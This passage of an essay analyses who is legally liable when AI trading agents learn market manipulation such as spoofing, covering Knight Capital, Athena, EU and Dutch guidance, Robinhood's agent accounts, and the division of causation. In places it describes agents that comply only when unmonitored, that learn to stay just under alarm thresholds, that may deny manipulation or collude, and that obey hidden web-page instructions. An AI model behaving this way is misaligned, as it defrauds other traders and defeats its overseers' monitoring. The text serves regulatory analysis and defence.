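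This is a strong argument against punishing designers for what their customers might do, but it is much weaker when designers know what a customer plans to do. A developer who reads that a client wants large visible orders that never trade can ask why. Asking takes little effort, and a legitimate client should be able to answer. Treating a deliberate refusal to ask as knowledge would therefore burden honest developers very little, as long as prosecutors had to prove that the developer actually suspected the truth.

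It would not cover the designer of an agent that learns to manipulate by itself, because that designer has no suspicious client to question. Negligence is the more natural standard there, and the main obstacle to it is the rule on pure economic loss. Legislators could let a regulator penalize careless design without letting every affected trader sue, which would avoid unlimited claims from strangers. They would also have to confine the duty to people who design or adapt software for trading, because a laboratory that trains a general-purpose model cannot test it against the rules of every market where someone might use it.

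## When the deployer is liable

The deployer, the firm that connects an agent to an exchange, knows which market the agent will trade in, unlike a laboratory that trains a general-purpose model. The deployer also chose the agent and can switch it off. Investigators who cannot prove that anyone intended to manipulate a market therefore tend to ask whether the deployer had adequate controls. Regulators designed most of the required controls for programs that malfunction, and these controls work less well against a program that has learned to manipulate.

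For US shares, these duties come mainly from the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It requires brokerages with access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, even when a customer directs the trading. The rule does not cover futures, so it would apply to the corn program only if that program traded shares. In the European Union, a directive called MiFID II and a technical standard under it, RTS 6, set more detailed duties for firms that trade with algorithms. A regulator can enforce any of these rules without proving that someone meant to mislead the market.

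### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known case under the market access rule is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, made an ordinary update to the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched this feature on, so on 1 August 2012 customers' orders switched it on again.

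The feature was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, which broke this safeguard, and nobody had retested the feature. In response to 212 customer orders, it made four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

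Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not set them up as alerts. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program. The program kept trading while engineers looked for the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old feature on those servers too.

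In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Someone who saw only the prices might well have suspected manipulation. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule and two rules on short selling, but it did not allege manipulation. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under the market access rule.

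The SEC called Knight's violations wilful, but in this part of securities law the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC also dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the losses, so a regulator can act against weak controls before they harm anyone.

### Testing an agent that keeps changing

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published guidance on algorithmic trading for national regulators. ESMA (2026) says the guidance also touches on artificial intelligence, which the EU rules on algorithmic trading do not specifically mention. The guidance is not binding, but firms should treat it as a statement of what supervisors expect, as the law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

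Under the guidance, a firm must retest its algorithms after any change that may alter their behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules, and must record and approve each such change. Stress tests must show that the firm's systems can handle twice the volume of messages or trades they processed over the previous six months.

The retesting duty is easy to apply to a program like Knight's, where a person installs each update. A Q-learning program that is still learning changes its table after every action, and any of those changes might alter what it does next. A firm could hardly run a full set of tests thousands of times a day. The obvious solution is to freeze the agent while the market is open, retrain it overnight and test the new version before the next session. The agent would adapt more slowly, which may reduce the firm's profit, but the firm would know which version was trading.

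The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, is concerned that retraining a model could undo earlier safeguards. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) therefore suggests that firms record each version of a model, its retraining, any changes to its objective and every human intervention, which is much the same information an investigator would want.

RTS 6 also prohibits algorithms from behaving in an unintended manner. The corn firm's best defence to an American spoofing charge is that nobody there intended the offers. If it traded in Europe, that defence would come close to admitting a breach of this rule. The firm might answer that it intended the program to pursue profit by any available strategy, but a regulator would probably find that more alarming.

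Ordinary tests can miss behaviour that depends on other programs. In *Monsters in the deep* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, recommended testing trading agents in simulated markets with other agents. He also suggested building regulators' rules into an agent's training, then checking whether the agent had learned to comply or merely to avoid getting caught. A firm could check this by running the same agent with and without a simulated surveillance system. If the agent posts false offers only when nobody is monitoring it, the firm should not use it. The test works only if the agent cannot tell that the whole market is simulated, which may be hard to ensure with a language model.

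### Why order limits miss learned spoofing

RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy without human approval. CMS explains that firms must have "hard blocks", which automatically stop an order that exceeds a limit. ESMA also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader before the order goes out.

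A mistake at Citigroup in London shows why a warning to the trader is not enough. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million accidentally created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it, but the trader overrode a pop-up warning and the rest went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* links part of ESMA's guidance to lessons from that crash. In 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total for failures in its systems and controls, not for manipulation.

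Knight had limits too, but they were not connected to anything that could stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

The same controls would do very little about the corn program's false offers.

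| Control | Knight's faulty program | The corn program |
|---|---|---|
| Compare orders sent with customers' orders | Would reveal the fault quickly | Does not apply, because there are no customers' orders |
| Limit on the size of each order | Little help, because the problem was the number of orders | Little help if 200 contracts is a normal size |
| Limit on the firm's total position | Would stop it | Little help, because the large offers never trade |
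| Limit on the number of messages | Would probably stop it | Little help, because a few hundred offers a month is not many |
| Alert for large orders that never trade | Little help, because its orders did trade | Would probably catch it |

Only the last of these controls checks for misleading behaviour. The others check for orders that are too large, too numerous or too expensive, and a program can mislead people without placing any such orders. But the market access rule also requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, and RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. A deployer that installs every standard order limit but never checks for spoofing has therefore met only some of these requirements.

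### Monitoring the agent and stopping it

A person cannot approve each order from a program that cancels its offers within half a second. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on human approval for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). But people can still decide in advance what should make the agent stop.

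For example, the corn firm could halt its program whenever fewer than 1% of its last 100 large offers had traded, while more than 30% of its small orders had. In the invented timeline above, the program posted 280 large offers over seven trading days, or about 40 a day, and none traded. This rule would have stopped the program on the third trading day, a week before the compliance officer noticed the pattern.

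A trigger like this can also fail if the firm retrains the program with a penalty for setting off the alarm. The program may then learn to let just over 1% of its large offers trade and keep misleading people with the rest. The firm would do better to keep some of its surveillance out of training and change the tests from time to time.

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, a function usually called a kill switch. CMS reports that, under ESMA's guidance, a firm must also be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and that the firm remains solely responsible for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. Not requiring consent is sensible because the supplier might be unavailable or might prefer to keep its product running.

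It is less clear who has these duties when an order passes through several firms. If a brokerage lets a client that is not an investment firm under MiFID II send orders through the brokerage's connection to an exchange, the brokerage alone is responsible for complying with the rules on algorithmic trading. But ESMA also seems to suggest that when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible. CMS says it is unclear how that would work in practice. The executing firm may see only ordinary orders and know nothing about the reward used to train the algorithm.

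A kill switch doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped the program. If many firms stopped their agents at once, they could remove buyers from a falling market, as happened in the 2010 flash crash. The deployer should decide beforehand who will take over the agent's positions and when reducing its trading would be safer than stopping it completely.

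### Reviewing what happened

The market access rule requires a brokerage to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the losses. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive didn't notice. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, although a correctly worded certificate would not have prevented the losses.

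An earlier incident, in October 2011, was a more useful warning. A trading desk at Knight accidentally used test data to generate real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A firm that deploys learning agents could easily repeat this mistake if it blocks the exact sequence of orders that caused trouble but keeps the reward that made the sequence profitable.

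In the EU, firms must assess their own compliance with RTS 6 every year, and ESMA now wants them to cover the effects of AI. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that the AFM also told firms to make AI one of the focus topics in this year's assessments. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. That may be enough to notice a missing limit, but probably not to recognise that an agent's reward encourages spoofing.

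### Athena and the intentions of employees

Deployers can also be liable for manipulation itself. In 2014 the SEC found that Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm, had used an algorithm to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq-listed stocks. Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction, and it announces shortly beforehand whether there are more orders to buy or to sell. If there were more orders to buy, Athena would agree to sell in the auction and then buy the shares it needed. It concentrated that buying in the last seconds before the close, which pushed up the price at which it was about to sell.

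People at Athena designed the algorithm, and the SEC used internal messages to show that they understood its effect on prices. Athena settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case is much closer to Michael Coscia's than to the corn program's because the software carried out a plan that people had already made.

A company has no mind, so the law has to attribute somebody's intention to it, usually through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The Commodity Exchange Act similarly attributes to a firm the acts of any "agent, or other person" acting for it within the scope of their employment. If a trader employed by the corn firm had posted the 280 false offers intending to cancel them, the firm would be liable even if its managers knew nothing about it.

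Replacing that trader with the program removes the liability. Vicarious liability transfers a wrong from one party to another, and the program cannot commit a wrong because it is not a legal person. The word "agent" in the statute probably doesn't cover the program either, since "other person" implies that the agent is a person too.

### Treating the program as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed closing this gap by treating an algorithm as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The corn program would easily qualify. The proposal would address Ayres and Balkin's worry about firms escaping liability through automation. It would also put the cost on the company, which decides how much to use the program and keeps the profit.

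Even if a court treated the program as an employee, the firm would be liable for spoofing only if the court also accepted that the program intended to cancel its offers. The simulated-market experiments described earlier could provide evidence of that, but the court would first have to choose a definition of intent.

Another difficulty is deciding when the program is doing its job. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does purely for private reasons, such as starting a fight over a girlfriend at a customer's office. A trading program has no private reasons to act, so everything it does with the firm's account would probably count as work. The firm would then be liable for the program's manipulation even if it had tested and monitored the program carefully. That is not necessarily unfair, because employers are already liable for employees they trained well. But human employees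 also have their own reasons to obey the law, such as the fear of prison, whereas the firm must supply all the restraint on a program.

The employee comparison is also harder to apply when a laboratory trains the model, a brokerage runs it and a customer supplies the goal. Under Diamantis's test, more than one of them might be the employer. The AFM's simpler suggestion is that every agent able to send or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a named person or company. If that agent created other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. This would make it much easier to find a responsible party, but legislators would still have to decide what the sponsor is liable for.

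### Whether a complex model is an excuse

The AFM report states that firms remain "fully accountable" for self-learning models, even though it accepts that such a model can discover spoofing without anyone intending it. In Europe this is a fairly natural reading of the law, since the Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation without reference to intent, but it would be a much bolder claim in the United States. The report is an exploratory study, not a ruling. It calls on supervisors to define clear standards of accountability before AI trading agents are in widespread use, so the AFM evidently thinks existing rules leave some questions open.

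Hall goes further and focuses on the individual manager. Firms often use a simplified explanation of a complex model to predict what it will do. In Hall's view, a manager is still to blame if the model departs from that explanation. The manager could have used a simpler model, and if the difference between the two causes harm, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". Hall notes that some firms already use complex models only to find promising trading signals, which they then build into more predictable programs.

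This argument is persuasive when applied to the firm. The firm chose the complex model because it expected to make more money, so it should bear the cost of surprises. The argument is weaker as a reason to punish the manager personally. A manager who tests a model carefully, limits its trading and stops it at the first sign of trouble has made a reasonable decision, even if the model does something nobody foresaw. Fining that manager might mainly discourage others from taking the job.

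Hall presented the risks in 2024 as possibilities, and the AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a later warning from Hall that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers.

### Whether penalties for weak controls are too low

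For an accident like Knight's, a penalty for weak controls seems about right, because weak controls were what the firm got wrong. The size of the penalty hardly matters for deterrence. The $12 million was less than 3% of what the error had already cost Knight, and the risk of such a loss gives firms a much stronger reason to pay for a second technician.

Learned manipulation makes money for the firm, which gives the firm a reason not to look for it. Suppose an agent's false offers earn $3 million a year, and surveillance that would catch them costs $400,000. By not looking, the firm gains $3.4 million. If there is a 20% chance that a regulator will find out and impose a $12 million penalty, the expected penalty is $2.4 million. Making the firm give up its profit as well raises the expected cost to 0.2 × (12 + 3) = $3 million, which is still less than the firm gains by not looking.

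That calculation assumes the firm knows about the offers, and a firm that knows may be guilty of something worse than weak controls. An honest firm that sees only a one-in-ten chance of its agent learning such a habit has an expected cost of $300,000, so it would save money by skipping the surveillance. Regulators could change this by inspecting firms' surveillance and penalising serious gaps before anything goes wrong. The date from which Knight was found in violation suggests they can do this. They could also set penalties according to the profit a firm made and how hard the behaviour was to detect.

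Regulators do not always treat weak controls as the lesser offence. Athena paid a far smaller penalty for manipulation than Knight did for its weak controls, though Athena was also a much smaller firm. A finding of manipulation also damages the firm's reputation and, in some cases, gives harmed traders a claim against it. Some people who traded during Knight's 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and a penalty for weak controls does not by itself compensate them.

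Even a deployer with excellent controls may miss a new form of manipulation. Under a rule that demands only reasonable controls, the firm would owe nothing and might keep the profit. Legislators could require it to give up that profit without calling it a wrongdoer. The firm would have little reason to complain, since it would lose only money it had made by misleading other traders.

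## When the user is liable

On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer pastes a link into an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, then opens and funds a separate account. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents take actions in outside apps. The agent can read the customer's positions in every Robinhood account but trade only in the separate one. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. Another, which leaves far more to the agent, is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

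When Robinhood reported its second-quarter results, nearly 100,000 customers had opened these accounts and put in a little over $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. By September there were about 200,000 customers, who had traded more than $1.6 billion, Finder reports. Other firms have launched similar products. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) mentions the brokers ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a version from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets customers set spending limits.

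These products make it hard to distinguish the user from the deployer, because the customer switches the agent on but the brokerage controls its access to the market. Each can therefore blame the other when something goes wrong, and the brokerages have done so in writing.

### What a broker's terms can do

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and for what the agents do. The claim about how agents are built is odd, because a customer who connects Claude did not build it. Robinhood states in the disclosures on its product page *Put institutional power to work* that customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders and that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

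The legal notice for Coinbase's *AgentKit*, a toolkit for building agents that use crypto wallets, is similar. Under it, an agent's acts "are NOT acts of Coinbase", and the user takes on all risks of loss and liability. These terms are easier to defend, since AgentKit is free code that developers use to build their own agents.

Before releasing an agent inside its app, Robinhood had employees test it under an *AI Agent Agreement*. The testers had to acknowledge that the agent's orders might amount to spoofing or other manipulation, and to accept full responsibility "regardless of whether you intended it". This contract was for employees, so it does not show what customers agreed to.

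Terms like these can decide whether the broker or the customer bears a loss. If an agent misreads a news story and loses $600 of a $1,000 account, the customer will probably bear the loss. These terms have limits, however, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act.

But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The SEC has not agreed to Robinhood's terms, and neither has a stranger who sold shares too cheaply because of a misleading order. The SEC could still penalise a brokerage for poor controls under the market access rule. And a customer who accepts a contract making them responsible for unintended spoofing still has not intended to spoof.

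The employees' agreement could even count against Robinhood, because a company that warns testers that its agent might spoof will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the spoofing.

### Responsibility for the trades and for their purpose

In law, a principal is someone who authorises another person, the agent, to act for them. The principal must honour deals the agent makes within that authority, and sometimes deals beyond it, if the principal gave the other side reason to think the agent had permission. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that software fits this arrangement badly because a program cannot consent to the relationship, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages.

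American statutes on electronic contracts fill some of the gap by recognising contracts made by an "electronic agent" even if no person reviewed them. The federal statute also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Cahill knows of no court that has squarely applied these statutes to a semi-autonomous AI agent, and advises users to assume that they will bear all the consequences of what their agents do.

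That advice is sensible for the trades themselves. Customers who open one of the new accounts authorise AI agents to "execute trades on your behalf" (Robinhood, 2026). Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most $200 on a share and it spends $900. The seller was anonymous and didn't know about the limit, so it would be unfair to undo the sale. The customer owns the share and can complain only to the broker or the agent's designer.

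The result could be the same if a criminal tricked the agent, for example by getting it to read a web page with hidden instructions to buy a share. Lawyers have not settled a similar question about payments. *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) quotes the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh, who says nobody knows how a standing instruction such as "manage my portfolio" fits the US rules on unauthorised electronic payments.

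A customer can be bound by an agent's trade without being liable for market manipulation. The statutes on electronic contracts can make the agent's order the customer's own, but they do not attribute the agent's reason for placing it to the customer. An employer can be liable for a human employee's fraud, but an AI agent, like the corn program, cannot commit fraud. American regulators therefore need evidence of the customer's own state of mind. A customer in Europe is more exposed, because the definition of manipulation there does not require intent and the orders came from the customer's account.

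### Three instructions to the same agent

Suppose a customer has $5,000 in an account, half of it in shares of a small company, which trade at about $4. The customer's agent posts large bids just below the market price, other traders see the demand and pay a little more, and the agent sells some shares to them and cancels the bids. It does this 40 times in a month, buying the shares back in between. Byrd's program built the same pattern from ordinary actions, and Robinhood's tools for agents let them place and cancel orders.

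If the customer's only instruction was "make money", an American regulator would have very little evidence of intent, since every investor wants to make money. The customer might not have seen the pattern. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, but a cancelled bid is not a trade, so to notice it the customer would have to look through the orders in the account's activity feed and understand what they meant.

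A customer who told the agent to "move the price up before you sell" asked for the price movement. Neil Phillips also asked for a price movement and left the individual trades to a banker. A prosecutor could argue that the customer wanted to draw in other buyers, which is the purpose that section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids.

If the agent were trading futures, spoofing would be harder to prove, because the customer may never have thought about how the agent would raise the price, let alone intended it to cancel orders. A beginner might also have meant only "wait for the price to rise". The rest of the conversation could settle both points, for example if the agent explained that it would post bids and withdraw them, and the customer replied "fine".

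Now suppose the customer wrote only "make money", and after a month the broker forwards a warning from the exchange that the account keeps withdrawing large bids just after selling and that this may mislead other traders. The customer reads it and types "make money" again, but now knows how the agent makes its money, much as the head of trading at the corn firm did on 11 June. Letting the agent carry on unchanged is at least reckless. That may be enough for a case about deceptive orders under section 10(b), but not for one under section 9(a)(2). The warning does not change what the customer intended during the first month.

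A vaguer warning about "irregular order activity" would prove much less, especially against someone who has never heard of spoofing. The customer's response also matters. Pausing the agent or forbidding it to post bids that are not meant to be filled would be reasonable. Asking the agent whether it has manipulated the market and accepting its denial would be a weak precaution, because a model's answer may be a poor guide to how it trades.

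### Thousands of customers with one agent

Suppose 5,000 customers one morning give the same model Robinhood's sample instruction about little-known companies. The model picks the same company for all of them and buys each customer 100 shares at about $4. Each purchase costs $400, but together they come to 500,000 shares and $2 million. If 250,000 of the company's shares normally trade each day, the price will probably jump. A few days later, the agents sell at about the same time to take a good profit. The price collapses, and people who bought late lose money.

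Each customer accounted for only 0.02% of the agents' buying, and a customer who read their whole account history would find an ordinary purchase and an ordinary sale. The combined trading looks to an outsider like a pump-and-dump, a fraud in which people drive up a share's price and then sell to latecomers.

Other parties may not have all the information either. A broker can examine its own customers' orders but not those at other brokers. The company behind the model may receive similar requests from customers of many brokers without knowing how much they traded in total. An exchange has all the orders sent to it but may not know which came from the same model. Customers of different brokers could often be using the same model, since Adoni counts ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, and nine of them allow Claude. Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman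 (2026), asked the SEC in June whether it had evaluated the risk that similarly trained agents could contribute to herding or manipulation.

Using the same model does not guarantee the same trades, however. Adoni reports that in recent public trading contests, models given the same instructions made wildly different decisions. Customers who copy a detailed strategy word for word are more likely to trade together than customers who only use the same assistant. The sums are also still tiny compared with the US stock market, so for now the danger is mostly to shares that few people trade.

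A customer's position would change if they knew about the other customers. If someone on a forum asks 5,000 people to start their agents at ten o'clock to push up a share price, that person intends the effect, and so do those who join in for that reason. A customer without such knowledge has done nothing wrong individually, but there is still the separate problem of how to divide responsibility for the joint harm.

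### India makes the broker responsible for the provider

In India, SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular to exchanges and brokers, allocates responsibility differently when retail customers trade through software connected to a broker. The broker is the principal, and the algorithm provider is its agent in the legal sense. The broker must check the provider before accepting it, handle customers' complaints and monitor the connection for prohibited activity. After several delays, SEBI (2025) applied the rules to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

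An exchange must approve each algorithm that a broker offers, and every order the algorithm generates must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. This would help a great deal with the 5,000 customers, because the exchange could add up all the orders with one identifier, notice that they came to twice the normal volume, and use a kill switch to stop that algorithm without stopping anyone else. This works across brokers only if a program has the same identifier at each one, which the circular does not specify.

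The rules suit fixed programs better than language models. If customers cannot see or replicate an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm and register it again whenever the logic changes. A company that updates its model every few weeks would struggle to comply.

The rules also leave a gap for customers who write their own algorithms. These customers have to register an algorithm only if it exceeds a certain number of orders per second, but an agent could mislead people with one large bid a minute. It is unclear whether typing a strategy into a general-purpose assistant counts as writing an algorithm.

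SEBI's circular gives the job of vetting and monitoring to brokers, who are able to do it. It does not make a broker guilty of manipulation whenever a customer's algorithm misleads people, or excuse a customer who asks for manipulation. Customers will probably have less choice, because brokers will avoid providers they cannot vouch for.

### How much to expect of a user

The argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to hand over the decisions and they keep the profit. If "I only asked it to make money" were always a complete defence, people could look for an agent with a reputation for moving the share prices of small companies, give it that instruction and avoid learning anything more. Investigators should ask both what a user told an agent to do and why they chose it.

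But most users have little information or control. Robinhood warns that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", yet makes customers responsible for monitoring them. Its employees' agreement adds that pausing the agent does not cancel orders it has already sent, so someone who pauses it after a warning could leave misleading bids in the order book. Even professionals may have trouble controlling agents. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that FINRA, the brokerage regulator, has warned that agents might act beyond their intended scope and authority.

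Careful monitoring would also make little financial sense for most customers. A customer with $1,000 in an account might hope to make 10%, or $100, a year. Checking the agent's orders for ten minutes every trading day would take about 42 hours a year, so they would earn less than $2.50 an hour. Many customers would not recognise spoofing if they saw it. A broker could instead run one automated check on all 200,000 customers' accounts.

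Approving each trade is also only a partial solution. Jaupi reports that users who remove approval requirements may take on more legal risk. That is reasonable when the harm is a bad purchase they could have refused, but less so for manipulation, because a customer could approve all 40 bids without noticing anything wrong with any of them. Approval would still make the scheme harder to carry out, since the agent would have to wait for the customer before posting each bid.

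It seems fair for customers to bear ordinary trading losses, which they can limit by deciding how much money to put in the account. They should also be responsible for manipulation that they ask for or allow to continue after a clear warning. Penalising them for a pattern they could not realistically have recognised would be much harsher, particularly when the broker could have detected it far more easily.

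## Dividing responsibility when no single agent caused the harm

When agents acting for 5,000 customers buy shares in the same small company on the same morning, each customer contributes almost nothing to the bubble that follows, so responsibility is hard to divide. The same problem arises with only four traders, where the arithmetic is easier.

Suppose four firms each run their own trading agent, and none knows what the others' agents are doing. One morning, each agent's buying pushes the price of a share up by 1% (all percentages here are of the starting price). Once the rise reaches 3%, trend-followers, who buy whatever has been rising, join in and add another 5%. The price peaks 9% above where it started and then falls back. People who bought near the top lose $9 million, or $1 million for each percentage point of the rise.

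### Whether any firm caused the rise

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. If Firm A had not traded, the other three would still have pushed the price up 3%, the trend-followers would still have joined, and the price would have risen 8% instead of 9%. Firm A is therefore the but-for cause of only one percentage point of the rise. The same is true of Firms B, C and D, so the four firms together account for $4 million of the losses. No firm is the but-for cause of the other $5 million, even though the trend-followers would never have bought if none of the firms had traded.

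If only three of the firms had traded, the price would have risen 8%. If any one of those three had stayed out, it would have risen only 2%, so each would have been the but-for cause of six percentage points. Adding a fourth firm increases the harm but cuts each firm's responsibility from $6 million to $1 million. A rule that reduces each firm's responsibility because more firms took part is hard to defend.

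The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for such cases in the 1980s, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Firms A, B and C, together with trend-followers ready to buy, are sufficient to produce the extra 5%. Without Firm A, the set is not sufficient, because B and C push the price up only 2%. Firm A is therefore a cause of the extra 5%, and the same reasoning applies to every firm.

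That seems right for four firms, but the test can produce too many causes. Suppose instead that 5,000 customers each had an agent that pushed the price up by 0.002%. Any 1,500 of them would be enough to reach 3%, and each customer is necessary to some group of exactly 1,500, so all 5,000 would count as causes of the extra 5%.

Some American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which lets a jury consider how much the defendant contributed. A jury would probably say yes for a firm that did a quarter of the initial buying and no for a single customer among 5,000, but the test sets no cut-off between them. Some courts add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, and under that rule the four firms again escape responsibility for the $5 million.

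### How much each firm should pay

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all of a shared loss from any one wrongdoer, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) recounts the best-known example, an earlier case in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both hunters liable for all of the damages unless one could clear himself.

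Under this approach, Firm A might owe its own $1 million plus all $5 million that the trend-followers added, or the full $9 million if a court decided that the loss could not be divided. This protects victims if the other three firms are bankrupt or abroad, but it is very hard on a small firm. Both hunters had been careless, however, and if all four trading firms took reasonable care, the victims could not use this rule against any of them. Even a careless firm might escape liability, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

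In Judith Sindell's case, the court adopted a different way of dividing a loss. Her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that this had caused her own tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made the pills.

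If each of the four firms did a quarter of the buying, each would pay $2.25 million of the $9 million loss. Victims who could sue only three of them would recover $6.75 million. If the loss were split equally among 5,000 customers, each would owe $1,800, which would often be less than the cost of suing that customer.

One drug company had made the pills that Sindell's mother took, but nobody knew which one. The difficulty with the four firms is that their contributions overlap, although their order records could show exactly what each of them did. This difference makes it easier to justify dividing the loss between them. Justice Richardson, dissenting in Sindell's case, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in her injury. That objection doesn't apply to Firm A, because it did contribute to the harm.

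Economists have a more precise method for overlapping contributions, called the Shapley value. It imagines the firms joining one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages the results over every possible order. Whoever joins third takes the rise from 2% to 3% and brings in the trend-followers, so that firm adds six points. A firm in any other position adds one. There are 24 possible orders, and each firm comes first, second, third and last in six of them. Its average contribution is therefore

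(1 + 1 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points

The four averages add up to the full 9%. When the firms are identical, this method gives the same answer as splitting responsibility by market share, but the results differ when the firms differ in size. Suppose Firm A raises the price by 2%, B by 1%, and C and D by 0.5% each.

| Firm | But-for contribution | Share by amount of buying | Average over all orders |
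|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 points | 4.5 points | about 4.92 points |
| B | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| C | 0.5 | about 1.13 | about 0.92 |
| D | 0.5 | about 1.13 | about 0.92 |

Firm A is now a but-for cause of the trend-followers' buying because, without it, the other three can push the price up only 2%. The averaging method gives Firm A more than half of the total because it is most often needed to reach the threshold.

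Each firm's share depends on who counts as a participant and can also depend on when each firm acted. In the original example, if the trend-followers count as a fifth participant, each firm's average falls to 1.75 points and the trend-followers are responsible for two. If accurate records show that Firm D bought only after the trend-followers had arrived, it did not help attract them and should be responsible for one point, leaving the other three firms with about 2.67 each.

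The formula doesn't account for foresight. If Firm A had run simulations showing that several agents like its own could set off a bubble, its average would still be 2.25. A court would first use the simulations to decide whether Firm A was at fault. If only Firm A was at fault, only it could be liable for carelessness. If several firms were at fault, a jury could assign Firm A a larger percentage of the responsibility because it knew more.

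### Why competitors may act alike but not agree to

The firms would be in much more trouble if they had agreed to buy together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect. Parallel conduct, in which competitors independently do the same thing, is legal, even if each watches the others and expects them to follow.

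Competitors often act alike for innocent reasons. If the cost of petrol rises, every petrol station will charge more. Courts would also struggle to say how a firm should obey a ban on parallel conduct. They can order two petrol stations not to discuss their prices, but they could hardly order one to ignore the price displayed across the road. An agreement also changes each firm's incentives, because a hotel that knows its rivals have promised not to undercut it can raise prices without losing guests.

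Economists use the term tacit collusion for coordination that raises profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. It is easily confused with the legal term tacit agreement, which covers an understanding that rivals reach through hints. A tacit agreement is still an agreement and can be illegal. The learning programs in Dou and colleagues' simulation kept their trading cautious without exchanging hints or promises, so their owners would probably not have violated Section 1.

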